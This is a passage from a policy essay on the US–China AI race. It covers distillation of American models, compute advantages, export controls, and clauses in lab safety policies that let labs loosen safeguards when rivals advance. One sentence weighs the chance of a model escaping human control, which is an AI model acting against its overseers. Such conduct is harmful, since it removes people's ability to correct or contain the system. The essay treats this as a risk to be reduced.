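A unilateral pause would eliminate the American lead after seven months, even if the critics are entirely right. If American labs instead worked at half speed for the year, they would finish about one month ahead of independent Chinese labs, and three and a half months ahead of Chinese labs that kept matching each release seven months later.

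The dispute is therefore mostly about what Chinese labs could do once they had caught up. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would still have the papers and open weights already released. They could generate training data with their own reasoning models, pay Chinese experts to write it, or train without a teacher model's examples, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. They also do their own research. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes work on efficiency, such as running models with 4-bit numbers, as much more central to Chinese labs than to American ones, largely out of necessity.

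Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* goes further and doubts that Chinese developers will remain followers. Chinese companies lead in electric cars, solar panels and 5G equipment, and the state has long moved capital quickly into industries it considers strategic. The essay also doubts that espionage drives Chinese AI. These are fair points, but Chinese companies could build their own factories for cars and solar panels, whereas they can't yet make enough advanced chips. In the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, forecasters expect the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, partly because it lacks a machine that only one Dutch company can make. If Chinese labs caught up during an American pause, they would probably pull ahead slowly.

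Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer's reply to Amodei, argues that export controls and competition between models may change the pace but can't stop the world from moving towards more advanced AI. That is plausible, but knowledge has to spread from somewhere. The argument gives a good reason to think that China will keep what it has learned, but a much weaker reason to think that it would have learned it at the same time without American labs.

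Partial dependence is the most likely of the three cases in the table. Chinese labs have invented enough on their own to rule out a complete stop, but they have seldom been first to a new kind of capability, so full speed is unlikely. How much they would slow is unknown, and half speed is only an illustration.

American labs could also slow their releases and continue their research in private. *America First* suggests this might hold back open models elsewhere while preserving the American lead. It would probably slow China more than a pause of the same length, since Chinese labs would have nothing new to copy and American labs would lose no time. It would not reduce the danger that worries Amodei most, AI that speeds up the development of its successors, because that happens inside the labs.

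Amodei's view has shifted. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct". By September 2026 he was proposing that AI companies in democratic countries agree to limit their pace, and he said they could coordinate without America losing its lead. He wants to keep the export controls, so he may think a shortage of chips holds China back more than a lack of American releases would.

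Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes that argument in full. Parrack considers a research lead of a few months unreliable, because China could erase much of it overnight by distilling American models or stealing their weights. The lasting American advantage is in computing power for AI, of which the US has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The speedup is smaller than 3.5 times because researchers can't run every experiment at the same time. On these figures, an American lab could give up almost half its research speed and still keep pace with its Chinese counterpart.

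Parrack's argument doesn't depend on Chinese labs slowing down, so it is a safer basis for American policy than hoping they would. But it relies on export controls and doesn't show what would have happened without OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Chinese safety practice as a baseline

A lab's defenders can also compare its precautions with those of Chinese labs. This comparison is useful only if American labs did not shape the Chinese precautions, and whether they did depends on the precaution.

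The most visible safety measures are frameworks in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will watch for and what it will do if a model has them. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group, counted 13 organisations with such a framework in October 2025. The only Chinese one was Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, and these influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. A Chinese framework that appeared after these developments can't show that Chinese developers would have written one unprompted.

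American labs have had little influence on other Chinese rules. China regulates how companies handle newly discovered software flaws, and Ding thinks these regulations might require a lab with a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview to report the flaws it finds to the government. A study that Ding cites found it unclear whom the regulations cover. The rule that models must embody socialist values also originated in China.

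Amodei says Anthropic improves the industry partly through competition for recruits. When someone joins because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies that made competing offers. After hearing this from a few candidates, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. Recruiting pressure depends on companies competing for the same people, and few researchers choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek. Chinese labs can learn from Anthropic's published safety methods, but they are mostly not subject to this pressure.

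Chinese labs are therefore a more independent baseline for voluntary precautions than for capability. Their precautions are weaker on the whole. Few leading Chinese labs publish safety evaluations, and Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far less often than American frontier models did. The difference is consistent with Anthropic's example having made American companies more careful, but Chinese labs also have less money, face different laws and give away more of their weights, any of which could explain it instead.

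Ding isn't convinced by Anthropic's argument that a large American lead would make labs more careful, and cites a mathematical model by Armstrong and colleagues of teams racing to build AI. In one version, adding teams raises the risk when capability is low and reduces it when capability is higher.

### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Several American companies include comparisons with rivals in their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that at least six, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, took competitors' models into account when assessing risk. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allows it to lower its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a model with a dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than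 the rival. Meta's highest risk level also depends on a comparison, since a model reaches it only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model.

The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve little if people who want to do harm can use another. Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if people planning an attack know about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the harm. It also adds to the risk of a model escaping human control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%. A company also has to judge a rival's model from outside, which is difficult given that Anthropic couldn't say for certain in May 2025 whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed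 a threshold.

Anthropic's clause has changed most. Its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and in consultation with the government. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. The February 2026 rewrite no longer commits Anthropic to keeping risk at safe levels regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

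The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as permission to release a potentially unsafe model if someone else did it first. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity, replies that earlier versions all included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is accurate for the 2024 and 2025 versions but a stretch for the 2023 version, because its exception was so narrow.

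In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay some models that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

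None of these policies requires a lab to consider where a rival's capability came from. Suppose a lab releases a well-guarded model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A rival distils it and gives away an unguarded copy, which adds a full point. If the first lab then dropped its safeguards, it would add another 0.1 points, which it could call small next to the existing 1.1. But its own release caused most of the 1.1. If the rival would otherwise have needed six more months to build its model, the release caused six months of that extra risk, or about half a percentage point. That is five times the amount the lab considers when it decides whether to drop its safeguards.

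Anthropic is the company most exposed to this problem, because it says that Chinese labs trained models on Claude's answers. If a model distilled from Claude ended Anthropic's significant lead, it would also end the company's promise to delay. Meta's definition has a similar weakness. Chinese labs built their early models on the design of Meta's LLaMA, so a Chinese model that keeps a new Meta model out of the highest category may be partly based on Meta's own work.

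A better rule would exclude from the comparison whatever a rival had learned from the company applying the rule. This would require estimating d, which nobody can do precisely, so a cautious company would assume that a rival it accuses of distillation depended on it heavily.

Competitive pressure may also be weaker than these clauses suggest. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety legislation proposed in America would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If effective computing power grows 24-fold a year, that would shorten the lead by about two days. Strange Loop Canon objects that rules slow an organisation by more than the added expense, and points to the strain that Facebook's lawyers, about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, put on the rest of the company. Even ten times the estimated effect would shorten the lead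 by only a few weeks. A long pause would shorten it much more, but most of the safeguards in these policies, such as filters that block dangerous requests, do not involve a pause.

### Tests that could settle the question

The best evidence would come from American models that Chinese labs could not use. Suppose an American lab releases one model as soon as it is finished and holds another back for six months, and Chinese labs match the first after seven months. If they depend on releases, they should match the second seven months after its release, or 13 months after the American lab finished it. If they work independently, they should match it seven months after it was finished, which is one month after its release.

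The closest real example is OpenAI's Q*, a possible forerunner of o1. Chinese labs produced nothing comparable while OpenAI kept Q* internal. That looks like dependence, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how far Q* had progressed in 2023.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a cleaner case in one respect, because Anthropic published the date its staff first had access, 24 February 2026. A Chinese model of equal ability by about October would have fitted the usual lag of seven months. But Anthropic announced the model and described its abilities in April, so Chinese labs had proof that such a model was possible before they could get answers from one, when Claude Fable 5 came out in June. A late match would therefore be evidence against their independence, while a match on time would show only that they could manage without the answers.

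Bans on access are poor tests of dependence when companies can get around them. OpenAI began to block API requests from China in July 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 and R1 within about half a year. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are based, and it says Alibaba's largest known campaign came after that. Anthropic did cut off access when it switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, but for less than three weeks, which is too short for any effect to show up in measurements as imprecise as Epoch AI's.

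OpenAI's troubles in the autumn of 2026 lasted longer. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. If Chinese labs depend on OpenAI, their progress should slow about seven months later, in the spring of 2027. But Anthropic and Google carried on, so Chinese labs had other models to follow. A steady Chinese pace would therefore not show that the labs could do without all three companies.

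A serious test needs several held-back models with reliable completion dates. Amodei wants every frontier company to admit outside evaluators and give them access like that of employees. Those evaluators could record the dates and publish them once the models were no longer secret.
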